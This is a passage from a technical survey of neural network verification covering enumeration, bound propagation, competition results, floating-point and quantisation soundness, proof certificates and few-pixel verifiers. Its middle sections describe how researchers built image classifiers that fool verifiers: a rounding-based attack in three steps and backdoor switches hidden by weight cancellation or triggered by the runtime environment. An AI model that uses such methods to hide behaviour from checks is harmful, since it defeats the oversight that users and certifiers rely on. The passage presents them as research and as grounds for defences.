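At 5.9 milliseconds per image, VGG-19 would need about 1.4 years to classify every transformed version of a single photograph. This is an estimate, since Pei and colleagues did not run this combination, and it leaves out the time to make the images. At the 7.5 milliseconds measured for rotation as a whole, the total would be about 1.8 years.

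Faster hardware shortens enumeration, but each added transformation still multiplies the running time by its number of settings. A machine that classified a hundred times as many images per second would need about five days. Each image can be classified independently, so a hundred such machines could split the list and finish in about 75 minutes. If the user then added contrast, with its 32,512 settings, the same hundred machines would need more than four and a half years.

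### A few passes for each piece

The time for a bound-based proof is roughly

setup + (number of pieces) × (passes per piece) × (time per pass).

During setup, CROWN bounds the hidden neurons by backward substitution from every layer, which takes far more arithmetic than running the network. If a network has d hidden layers of h neurons each, one run takes about d·h² multiplications, ignoring the input layer. To bound the neurons in layer k, CROWN carries h weighted sums back through k − 1 layers, and each sum takes h² multiplications per layer. Over all the layers, this adds up to d(d − 1)h³/2 multiplications, which is (d − 1)h/2 times as many as one run. With six layers of 256 neurons, the setup takes as much arithmetic as 640 runs.

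For a brightness shift of up to 100 levels in either direction, enumeration needs 201 runs. On this network, that would take less arithmetic than CROWN's setup, but it would not cover fractional shifts.

The computation needed for setup grows faster than that for a single run, but it is predictable, and graphics processors handle the multiplications involved well. The verifier usually reuses the same bounds for every piece, so each piece then needs one backward pass per step of slope optimisation.

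The number of pieces is much harder to predict. It is 1 if the first bound is above zero, and it can reach 2^k in a network with k unstable neurons. Errors in the bounds accumulate with depth, and a wider perturbation set makes more neurons unstable. Training can affect the number of pieces more than either depth or the width of the perturbation set, as De Palma found by comparing networks with the same design.

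One competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Kaulen and colleagues describe how it takes a network from an older benchmark and rewrites it so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons. It is easy to see that this is possible. If a neuron's value z always lies between 1 and 3, then

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of the new ReLUs are unstable. The benchmark contains original and rewritten networks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of its 220 instances, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. Enumeration would take almost the same time on both versions of a network, because the rewriting adds only a little arithmetic to each run.

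Verifiers can also easily solve some problems that are hard in theory. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Trying every combination of true and false could take up to 2^100 runs, or about 10^30, but in 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 100 instances.

Bounding has become much faster since Pei and colleagues built VeriVis. They noted then that Reluplex could verify only networks with five inputs and about 300 neurons. Some standard properties of those networks, which were designed for collision avoidance, took days to check, and some checks never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

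### Splitting a transformation multiplies the work too

A verifier that divides the range of each of p transformation parameters into m intervals has m^p boxes to bound, so the number of boxes grows exponentially with p, as the number of images does in enumeration. Whether this is better than enumeration depends on how wide the intervals can be.

For rotations of up to 10° on a 32×32 image, scaling down the list for a 224×224 image gives roughly 1,400 rotated images to check if the software copies the nearest pixel. Super-DeepG used pieces 1° wide on MNIST, and 20 of these would cover the same range. FGV, which uses plain intervals, needs 100,000 pieces on CIFAR-10, about 70 times the number of images on the list. Both tools cover blended rotations, for which no practical list exists. With three parameters, 20 pieces per parameter make 8,000 boxes, and 100,000 per parameter make 10^15.

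The competition benchmark MetaRoom also uses very narrow ranges. Its 100 networks recognise indoor objects from a moving camera. Each instance covers a small camera movement, such as a turn of up to 0.00025° in either direction, and encloses the possible pictures in a box of pixel values. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances in 2025, but covering turns of up to 2° in either direction would take 8,000 boxes, each spanning 0.0005°.

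An extra layer can represent a brightness shift exactly, so the verifier has to divide the range of shifts only if the bounds inside the network are too loose.

### What the competitions measure

Ladner and colleagues ranked thirteen tools in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN came first, vibecheck second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. A team at Stony Brook University wrote vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Their tool combines known techniques, including star sets, slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors.

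SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, came ninth, two places ahead of nnenum. SuperSimple's developer entered it in all 30 benchmarks, while nnenum's team entered only 12, and a tool scores nothing on a benchmark it skips. The ranking therefore doesn't show that splitting is useless.

The rules were much the same in both years. Each team chose one of several cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance had a time limit, and the total for a benchmark was capped at six hours. The best tool on a benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, with no bonus for speed. Teams could tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance, so the results reflect expert use and may be better than an ordinary user would get.

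The 2025 competition ranked seven tools. Out of a possible 1,600 points in the main track, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9, NeuralSAT 1,430.2 and PyRAT 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on the same design, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Four of the benchmarks test image classifiers against pixel noise:

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proved | α,β-CROWN: refuted | NeuralSAT: settled | PyRAT: settled |
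|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 112 | 86 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 153 | 103 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | not entered | 14 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 67 | 83 |

ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, which involves multiplying neuron values. These products are harder to bound than a ReLU.

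The table leaves out NNV, which reported proofs for 190 of the CIFAR-100 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at most 171 of the properties can be true, and at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be wrong. A second version of the scoring, which allows for small rounding differences in counterexamples, penalised NNV for exactly 19.

The largest network in the table has the best results and the smallest networks have the worst, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation bounding takes. But the perturbation sets also differ. Some VGG-16 instances change only one pixel, while others change all 150,528 values. The six-hour cap also allowed an average of up to 20 minutes for each VGG-16 instance, compared with 100 seconds for each instance of the other three benchmarks.

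These shares are not certified accuracy, because the benchmark designers removed many easy images. For the vision transformers, they excluded every image for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple version of CROWN easily found a proof. For the ResNets, they removed the images that CROWN could prove but kept some with known counterexamples to check soundness.

The percentage of a benchmark that a tool verifies can differ greatly from the network's certified accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. CROWN proves that 300 of these are robust, an attack succeeds on another 300, and the remaining 200 become the benchmark. A tool that proves 125 of those robust has verified 62.5% of the benchmark, but the network's certified accuracy is (300 + 125)/1,000, or 42.5%.

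### Different verifiers solve different instances

A competition score also hides which instances each tool solved. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per instance. The main comparison uses a noise radius of 0.012, or about three grey levels. On ordinary ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances per row, no verifier solved everything that the others could:

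| Test collection and hardware | Best single verifier | Solved by it | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary processor | VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,913 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary processor | Neurify | 915 | 972 |
| MNIST, graphics processor | β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,308 |
| CIFAR-10, graphics processor | BaDNB | 2,332 | 2,364 |

A user can solve more instances by splitting the available time between two tools. On CIFAR-10, running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each solved 963 instances, compared with 915 for a full hour of Neurify alone.

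The tool that solves the most instances on its own doesn't always add the most to a group of tools. Of the three tools that run on graphics processors, β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances, but the other two together solved every instance that β-CROWN did. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved 250 instances that neither of the other two solved.

Some of these differences don't come from the methods. Most of the MNIST instances that Neurify missed belong to networks whose image format it can't read. On CIFAR-10, the tools for graphics processors found counterexamples for 2,262 of the 2,364 solved instances and proved the property for only 102, so the comparison there mostly measures how well they find counterexamples.

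König also ran all the tools with their default settings, and the tools date from about 2022 or earlier. α,β-CROWN's developers tuned it for the 2025 competition, where it came first or tied for first on all sixteen main benchmarks under the second version of the scoring. Other tools may still have solved individual instances that it missed.

### Memory and several graphics processors

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. With 2,048 inputs in a batch, CROWN needed 26.8 gigabytes of memory, more than the 24 gigabytes on the largest graphics card available in the 2026 competition.

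In June 2026, researchers presented two ways of splitting this load between two graphics processors. The first splits both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds. It halved the memory per processor to 13.5 gigabytes but makes the bounds much looser in deep networks.

In the second, each processor stores half of the weights and collects all of a layer's weights only while working on that layer. The bounds stay identical to the last bit. On networks with four to eight layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

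Adding more processors would bring diminishing returns. With d layers of h neurons, P processors and C coefficient matrices in memory at once, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate that each processor must hold about

(d/P + 1 + C)·h²

numbers, compared with (d + C)·h² on a single processor. Only the first term shrinks as P grows. The formula predicts savings of 12% to 21% for four layers and two processors, less than they measured, so it is only a rough guide.

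The second method saved almost no memory during branch and bound, because α,β-CROWN stores the slopes of every neuron for every piece it is working on, and these take up far more space than the weights. For one MNIST network, the weights took 1.5 megabytes, while the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes with 4,096 pieces in a batch. Peak memory was 1,537 megabytes on one processor and 1,541 megabytes on each of two. For a medium-sized ResNet on CIFAR-100, it fell only from 960 to 930 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among processors. Their methods reduce memory use but not running time, so for speed they suggest giving each processor different pieces of the input range.

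### Why the published times are hard to compare

Jia and Rinard timed enumeration and a bound-based verifier on the same collision-avoidance networks. The published times for image classifiers come from much less similar tests. VeriVis, which uses enumeration, needed 714.5 seconds per photograph for rotations of up to 2°, while Super-DeepG, which uses bounds, needed 3.73 seconds per TinyImageNet picture for rotations of up to 5°. Because the tests differ, the roughly 190-fold gap between these times does not measure how much faster bounding is.

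The VeriVis photographs are 3.5 times as wide as Super-DeepG's images, which makes the list of rotations for any given range about 43 times as long. The networks and hardware also differ, and VeriVis covers rotations that copy pixel values, while Super-DeepG covers rotations that blend them. Enumeration gives a definite answer for every image it finishes, but Super-DeepG certified only 18% of its TinyImageNet images and left the others without a proof.

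Even two runs of the same verifier can be hard to compare. In early tests, Vorobyov and Ilyushin's two-processor version seemed to have a 27-fold advantage over the ordinary one. The ordinary version was automatically enlarging its batches and discarding some pieces early, so the two were doing different amounts of work. The advantage disappeared when both versions had to process the same pieces.

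## Does the proof hold for the deployed system?

Most verifiers prove a statement about an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. The network in a phone or an aircraft rounds after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the number format, the software library and the chip. The errors are usually tiny, but they can matter when the margin is also tiny. Someone can also design a network to deceive a verifier by making the label depend on a rounding error.

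### How the order of addition changes the result

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. In the 64-bit format, which keeps about sixteen digits, both orders give 1.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the software chooses an order that suits the hardware. A graphics processor adds many groups of numbers at once, and the groups can change with the batch size. Even ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways. Libraries also offer several algorithms for convolution. One of them, Winograd convolution, is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors.

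In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed a single pixel value by up to a millionth and recorded the classifier's scores. The scores jumped irregularly. No ReLU had switched on or off, so rounding caused the jumps.

### Finding images where rounding decides the label

Jia and Rinard used these jumps to attack networks that had passed verification. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The noise radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The attack takes three steps:

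1. Darken a picture until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust. Multiplying the pixel values by a factor smaller by another 10^-7 would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image with the lowest margin in the ball around the darkened picture. In exact arithmetic, this margin is barely above zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10^-7 to small patches of that image, without leaving the ball. Keep each change that lowers the margin in the deployed network, and stop if the label becomes wrong.

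The first step works because the lowest margin in the ball changes continuously as the picture gets darker. If it starts above zero and ends below zero, it must pass through every small positive value in between.

The team tried the attack on 32 pictures from each collection, with five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. It succeeded most often against Winograd convolution, in 32 of 64 cases. In each success, the deployed network mislabels an image inside the ball, although the verifier had ruled this out. These rates don't show how often proofs fail on ordinary pictures, because the attack darkens each picture to the point where the proof is most fragile.

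Loose bounds give some protection against this attack. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures robust but none of the darkened ones, because its lower bound on the margin falls below zero well before the true margin does.

That protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one with two scores. The first is the output of a ReLU whose input never rises above zero in exact arithmetic, and the second is always 10^-7. CROWN proves that the ReLU always outputs zero, so the second score is always higher. In the deployed network, rounding can lift the first score above 10^-7, and they found images where this happened for all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by 10^7 makes them look normal and also enlarges the error.

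A user therefore can't solve the problem by proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. No minimum margin is safe either, because an attacker can scale the scores to exceed it.

### A backdoor that a complete verifier missed

Rounding can hide much larger failures than a label that flips near a boundary. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, added a backdoor to an MNIST classifier, meaning a hidden pattern that changes the network's behaviour. The trigger is the brightness p of the top left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST picture. Three neurons form a switch:

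- A = ReLU(1 − 20p)
- B = ReLU(1 − 2A)
- C = ReLU(10^17 · B − 10^17 + 1)

If p is 0, A is 1 and both B and C are 0. If p is 0.05 or more, A is 0, B is 1, and C should be 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 = 1. When C is 1, it turns on a part of the network that moves every label up by one, so a 7 becomes an 8.

The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right value for C. The solver inside MIPVerify evidently combines the terms in another order. Even 64-bit floating-point numbers can't represent 10^17 + 1 exactly, so rounding removes the 1, C stays at 0 and the backdoor seems never to open.

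MIPVerify reported an error rate of 4.38% under noise of radius 0.1, the same as for the original network. The true rate was 100%, because noise of 0.05 in one pixel is enough to trigger the backdoor on any image.

For a simpler version of the switch, the team tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers, and every verdict was wrong. Weights of 10^17 would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so the team also spread such a weight over 20 or 50 extra layers. Over 50 layers, the factors need to average only about 2.1 to reach 2^54. When the factors multiplied to 2^54, between 92% and 99% of these disguised networks still fooled all three solvers, and at larger values all of them did.

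Zombori and colleagues also propose a defence that randomly changes every weight by up to one part in a billion. The two large weights then differ by up to about 10^8 and no longer cancel, so the 1 no longer matters. In about half of cases, the difference keeps the switch off permanently, and in the rest the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, it detected the backdoor for 98.3% of the test pictures. The changes are too small to affect the classifier's ordinary accuracy, so a certifying body could approve the altered network instead of the original. The team expects other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

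### Correct bounds on the wrong calculation

Bound propagation can avoid the solver's mistake by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the limits always contain the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász et al., 2025) argues that this is still not enough, because the deployed network doesn't produce the exact result.

A verifier's limits can exclude the deployed network's output if the two add numbers in different orders. Take the sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1. If the verifier cancels the large numbers first, no rounding occurs and both its limits are 1, the exact sum. If the deployed network adds the 1 before it subtracts, it gets 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is outside those limits. Szász's team distinguishes theoretical soundness, which covers the exact output, from practical soundness, which covers the output that the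 deployed system can produce.

They use the gap to build networks that detect the environment they run in. A neuron like the one above can reveal the number format or the order of addition. The attacker connects it to a backdoor that stays inactive in most environments and flips the predicted classes in a chosen one. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

A verifier can allow for every order of addition by widening its limits. If a neuron adds n products w₁v₁, …, wₙvₙ, then, whatever the order, the rounding error is at most about

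n · u · (|w₁v₁| + … + |wₙvₙ|),

where u is about 6 × 10^-8 for 32-bit numbers and 10^-16 for 64-bit numbers. For 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 10, the 32-bit error is at most about 0.0006. For Zombori's neuron C in 64-bit arithmetic, the allowance is larger than the 1 that opens the backdoor. The verifier could then no longer prove that C stays at 0, so it would not certify the network on that basis.

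The formula covers ordinary sums, but not every algorithm a library may use. Winograd convolution or a less precise number format would require a new analysis. Jia and Rinard say that some bound-based verifiers, including DeepPoly, already allow for rounding in ordinary sums, and they recommend that such verifiers list the implementations their proofs cover.

### What enumeration gains

Because enumeration can run the deployed program itself, whatever rounding occurs in the program also occurs in the test.

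A brightness test would find Zombori's backdoor. The trigger value of 0.05 lies between 12 and 13 grey levels, so brightening any MNIST picture by 13 levels activates the backdoor. Enumeration would record a wrong label there even if no one suspected a backdoor. A rotation test would probably miss it, because rotating an MNIST digit leaves the top left corner black. The rotation result would still be correct, since a bright corner is outside that perturbation set.

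The result still applies only to the program that ran the test. If the user tests on a workstation and deploys on a phone, the phone may add the products in a different order and so round differently. Even on the same machine, a library may use one algorithm for a single image and another for a batch of 64. Most of VeriVis's speed comes from batching, but a car or a phone may classify one image at a time. A label that was correct in the batch could then be wrong in use if its margin is about as small as the rounding error.

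Some programs for graphics processors also add numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish, so two runs on the same image can give different scores. Running each image once therefore checks only one of the possible results. Zombori's team points out that parallel addition can allow exponentially many orders, and a proof has to cover them all.

A camera system may also compress, crop or resize a picture before the network receives it. If the test applies a brightness shift after resizing but the real shift happens before it, rounding can produce images missing from the enumerated list. Jia and Rinard's input rounding for collision-avoidance networks removes small differences of this kind in the inputs, but not differences that arise inside the network.

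A careful user would fix the batch size, hardware and library versions, turn on deterministic execution, test the whole pipeline and record the smallest margin. If that margin is 0.4 and the implementations' outputs differ by 0.0001, changing the batch size almost certainly won't alter a label in an honestly trained network. But a network from an untrusted source could contain a hidden switch triggered by the batch size.

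### Networks that calculate with integers

Integer arithmetic avoids most of these problems, because adding integers in any order gives the same result as long as no total is too large for its register. Many phones and small devices already use quantised networks, which replace floating-point numbers with integers, such as 8-bit ones.

With F bits after the binary point, the network stores a value a as the integer nearest to 2^F · a. For F = 2, it stores 0.75 as 3. To multiply 0.75 by 0.75, it calculates 3 × 3 = 9, divides by 4 and drops the fraction. The result is 2, which represents 0.5, while the exact product is 0.5625. This rounding is much coarser than in floating-point arithmetic, but the rule is fixed, so a verifier can model it exactly.

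A proof for the original network doesn't carry over to its quantised version, and using more bits doesn't always help. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner give the example of 5/16 (0.3125), which rounds to 0.5 with one bit after the binary point, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three. If the label is correct only when this value is above 0.3, the network is right with one bit, wrong with two and right with three.

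To verify quantised networks exactly, the team translated them into logical formulas about individual bits and passed these to the solver Boolector. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, they rearranged each long sum into a balanced tree. This cut the median time for a 6-bit network from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. For networks with more bits, every instance that kept the original order exceeded the 16-hour limit.

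They tested an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons against noise of one or two grey levels. All versions of the network produced a definite result for 244 pictures:

| Bits | Accuracy | Correct and robust | Robust in exact arithmetic but not when quantised | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 3 h 41 min |
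| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

Much of the 25% at 6 bits consists of pictures that the quantised network already mislabels without any noise. The total share of robust pictures never falls as the number of bits rises, so the irregular behaviour appears only in individual pictures, some of which were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10. Giacobbe and colleagues also found the opposite error, where the quantised network was robust and the original was not, in 3.3% of pictures at 6 bits and 0.4% at 10.

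Exact verification has become much faster since then. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) first calculate an interval containing each neuron's possible values. If the interval shows that a neuron is always off or never reaches its upper limit, they remove the impossible cases from the formula. On a 6-bit MNIST network, they settled 318 of 391 instances, compared with 115 for the earlier formula using the same solver. The median time for settled instances fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Without the intervals, their method settled only 107, so bound propagation accounts for most of the improvement. At a noise radius of four grey levels, 44% of instances still ran out of time.

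### Are quantised networks harder to verify?

The same paper proves that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and is probably larger, so quantised networks seem harder to verify than those with exact arithmetic.

The proof uses very long numbers. A number with 2^k bits has one bit for each way of setting k true-or-false variables, so a single neuron can hold a truth table. Writing down the width 2^k takes only about k binary digits, which keeps the description of the problem short. The property to be proved can then include bit-by-bit comparisons of these numbers. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the language for stating such properties can express more than most users need.

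Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, find that many readers misunderstood the result. They separate the cases:

| Network | Properties written as linear inequalities | Properties about individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | not covered |
| Weights already stored in the deployed format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
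| Exact weights, with a fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, with any floating-point format given separately | NP-complete | at least PSPACE-hard |

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer language for properties, rather than to quantisation. But in their table, bit-level properties remain NP-complete when the weights are already in the deployed format, so the richer language alone is not enough. The jump also requires a separate number format, whose width can be enormous.

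Local robustness on an 8-bit chip involves neither. Linear inequalities are enough to express the problem, because each pixel value lies between two limits and a counterexample needs a rival score at least as high as the correct one. Proving robustness for the chip's integer arithmetic is therefore in the same worst-case complexity class as proving it for exact arithmetic. Current tools are still far better at exact arithmetic, where they handle networks with millions of parameters.

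### Checking the verifiers

A proof can also be wrong because of a programming error in the verifier. SoundnessBench used planted counterexamples to expose the average-pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and it led to a benchmark of the same name in the 2025 competition. Every instance in the competition benchmark has a counterexample, so any "proved" verdict is a mistake. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this version uses only fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs and steps that rearrange values. It has no pooling layers, so it could not have revealed the average-pooling bug.

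The SAT ReLU benchmark tests whether a verifier misses solutions that exist or reports solutions that don't. Of its 100 encoded formulas, 50 have a solution and 50 do not, and the designer knows in advance which are which.

A tool that earns 10 points for a right verdict and loses 150 for a wrong one gains from guessing only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. But the organisers can penalise a false proof only if they have a counterexample. The vision transformer benchmark leaves out images with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

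Rounding affects the scoring too. Some tools reported counterexamples with output scores that were missing or differed from those the organisers calculated. The organisers ignored the reported scores and ran each input again in ONNX Runtime, a common program for running neural networks. A counterexample that depends on rounding may therefore pass in one program and fail in another.

A proof can come with a certificate that another program can check, just as a counterexample can be checked. For the network with the margin 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and x between −1 and 1, the certificate would cover the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. When x ≥ 0, the margin is 1.2 − x, so a counterexample would need x to be at least 1.2, which is impossible because x is at most 1. The same reasoning rules out a counterexample when x ≤ 0.

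A certificate generally lists the cases and, for each one, the multiples of the inequalities that add up to a contradiction. Such multiples always exist if a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding them may take hours, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition, which a small program can do with exact fractions. The certificate grows with the number of cases, so a proof with millions of cases needs a very large file.

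Marabou can produce certificates of this kind. In 2025, researchers presented a checker for them written in Imandra, a system for machine-checked mathematics, and proved that the checker accepts only valid certificates. A user therefore doesn't have to trust Marabou's code or its rounding. But the certificate covers the network only in exact arithmetic, so it would not rule out the wrong labels that Jia and Rinard found in deployed networks.

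## Can enumeration and bounding be combined?

Many perturbation sets have one part that is easy to list and another that is not. If someone may repaint any four pixels of a photograph, the choice of pixels is discrete, but each pixel's new value can lie anywhere in a range. A verifier can list the choices of pixels and, for each choice, calculate one bound that holds for all the possible new values. In general, it covers the perturbation set with N simpler sets and calculates a lower bound on the margin over each. The lowest of the N bounds is a lower bound for the whole set. The simpler sets may overlap, but every perturbation must belong to at least one of them.

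Splitting a range of rotation angles into intervals works the same way. The method is practical only if N, the number of sets, is small enough, and much of the research on it is therefore about covering the same changes with fewer sets.

### Four pixels out of 784

A few-pixel change alters at most t pixels, each to any value. (Mathematicians call the set of all such images an L0 ball.) In a 28×28 image, the number of ways to choose four pixels is

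784 × 783 × 782 × 781 / 24 = 15,621,558,876,

or about 1.56 × 10^10. With 256 grey levels per pixel, each choice allows about 4.3 billion images, so plain enumeration would need up to 6.7 × 10^19 runs of the network.

A verifier can cover all 4.3 billion images for one choice of four pixels with a single box, in which those pixels range from black to white and the other 780 keep their values. There are 15.6 billion such choices, so at a thousandth of a second per box, checking one picture would take about six months.

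A single box around the whole set also fails. Any of the 784 pixels could be among the four, so the smallest such box lets every pixel vary from black to white. It contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives all images the same label.

### One proof for many groups

Calzone, a verifier that Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, uses boxes of intermediate size. If the label stays correct however a group of 50 pixels changes, it also stays correct when only four of those 50 change. One proof for a group of 50 therefore covers 230,300 groups of four. Covering all 15.6 billion choices of four pixels takes at least 67,832 groups of 50, and more in practice because the groups overlap.

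A list of larger groups that contains every smaller group at least once is called a covering design. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, and seven groups of three are enough to cover them:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

If the verifier proves all seven boxes, no change to two pixels can alter the label. If only the box for {1,2,3} fails, the verifier can check the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} separately, for a total of ten boxes instead of 21.

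Larger groups cover more choices, but their boxes are harder to prove. Calzone balances the two as follows:

1. Sample random groups of different sizes to estimate how often a bound-based verifier can prove their boxes, and how long it takes.
2. Use these estimates to choose the group sizes that should give the shortest total time.
3. Cover the image with groups of the chosen size and bound the margin over each group's box.
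4. If a box fails, cover its group with smaller groups and check those.
5. If the box for a group of only t pixels fails, settle it exactly with a mixed-integer program.

The last step makes the method complete. Calzone typically verified changes of up to five pixels in a few minutes per image, though the hardest cases took a few hours. A mixed-integer program for the whole problem was already too slow at three pixels.

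*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira et al., 2024) presents Calzone's successor, CoVerD, which also allows coverings whose groups differ in size. Building many large coverings to compare would take too much time and memory, so CoVerD predicts the distribution of group sizes in each candidate and builds only the best one. CoVerD was up to 5.1 times faster on average than Calzone.

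### Counting only the worst changes

The box for a group of 50 pixels lets all 50 change at once, although at most four may. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes much of this slack inside the bound calculation. Backward substitution gives a lower bound that is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the verifier can calculate how far each pixel could lower the bound. For a box, the verifier subtracts all these drops from the bound's value at the original image, but if at most t pixels can change, it needs to subtract only the t largest.

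In the paper's example, a neuron calculates 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, where each input is between −1 and 1. Its value at the original input is 3.95, and changing y₁, y₂ and y₃ can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. The lower limit is −12 if all three inputs can change and −10.6 if only two can. Small improvements like this throughout the example network raise the lower limit on its output from −1 to 0.05, which is enough for a proof.

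This method lets the verifier bound the whole few-pixel set without listing any groups, but the bound is usually too loose to prove robustness. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried it with a single changed pixel on eight networks. On a fully connected MNIST network trained against attacks, it proved robustness for 94 of the 97 images that Calzone had shown to be robust. It proved robustness for none of the 94 such images on the largest MNIST network, and for none on networks for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

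The same bounds work much better on small groups of pixels. When the team used them in CoVerD, which checks groups of at most 200, its hardest robustness proofs ran 1.24 to 7.07 times faster.

### Fixing some of the changed pixels

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), the newest few-pixel verifier, sets the amount of enumeration separately for each image. It builds on the fact that a verifier can fix some of the changed pixels and leave the others open. For example, a verifier can check all changes to pixel 1 and any three others as a single problem, which covers about 80 million groups of four pixels.

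Suppose the linear bound is 10 at the original image, and the four pixels that can lower it most can lower it by 4, 3, 2 and 2. These drops sum to 11, so the bound for the whole set is −1 and the proof fails. Now suppose pixel 1 must be one of the four changed pixels and can lower the bound by only 0.5. The largest possible drop is then 4 + 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 9.5, which leaves a bound of 0.5, so a single check verifies all 80 million groups that include pixel 1. If the check fails for another pixel, the verifier fixes a second pixel along with it and tries again.

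FocusBranch can also require that a certain number of the changed pixels come from a larger group, which it then divides using covering designs. It samples both kinds of problem before it starts and chooses the plan with the shortest predicted time. As in Calzone, an exact solver resolves any problems that remain at the end.

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks and compared FocusBranch with CoVerD using the tighter bounds. They left out images that the network misclassified or for which they already knew a counterexample:

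| Pixels that may change | Images to prove | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD with tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD proved 100 images at five pixels. The time limit was 30 minutes for most networks, while CoVerD's developers had allowed five hours, so a longer limit would probably have narrowed the gap. Part of FocusBranch's advantage also comes from bounding many pieces at once on a graphics processor. This accounts for most of the gain on convolutional networks, because fixing only some pixels rarely saves time there.

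On one MNIST network, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 images when it used both ways of splitting, 56 with covering designs alone, and 49 when it only fixed pixels one at a time.

These networks are small, with at most 34,688 neurons. Deng and colleagues tested the largest on only ten images, with three changed pixels. FocusBranch proved the network robust on eight of the nine images it classified correctly, taking an average of 13 minutes each. They also tested ten CIFAR-10 images with three changed pixels and proved robustness for four of the five that remained after excluding images with known counterexamples.

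### Stickers and patches

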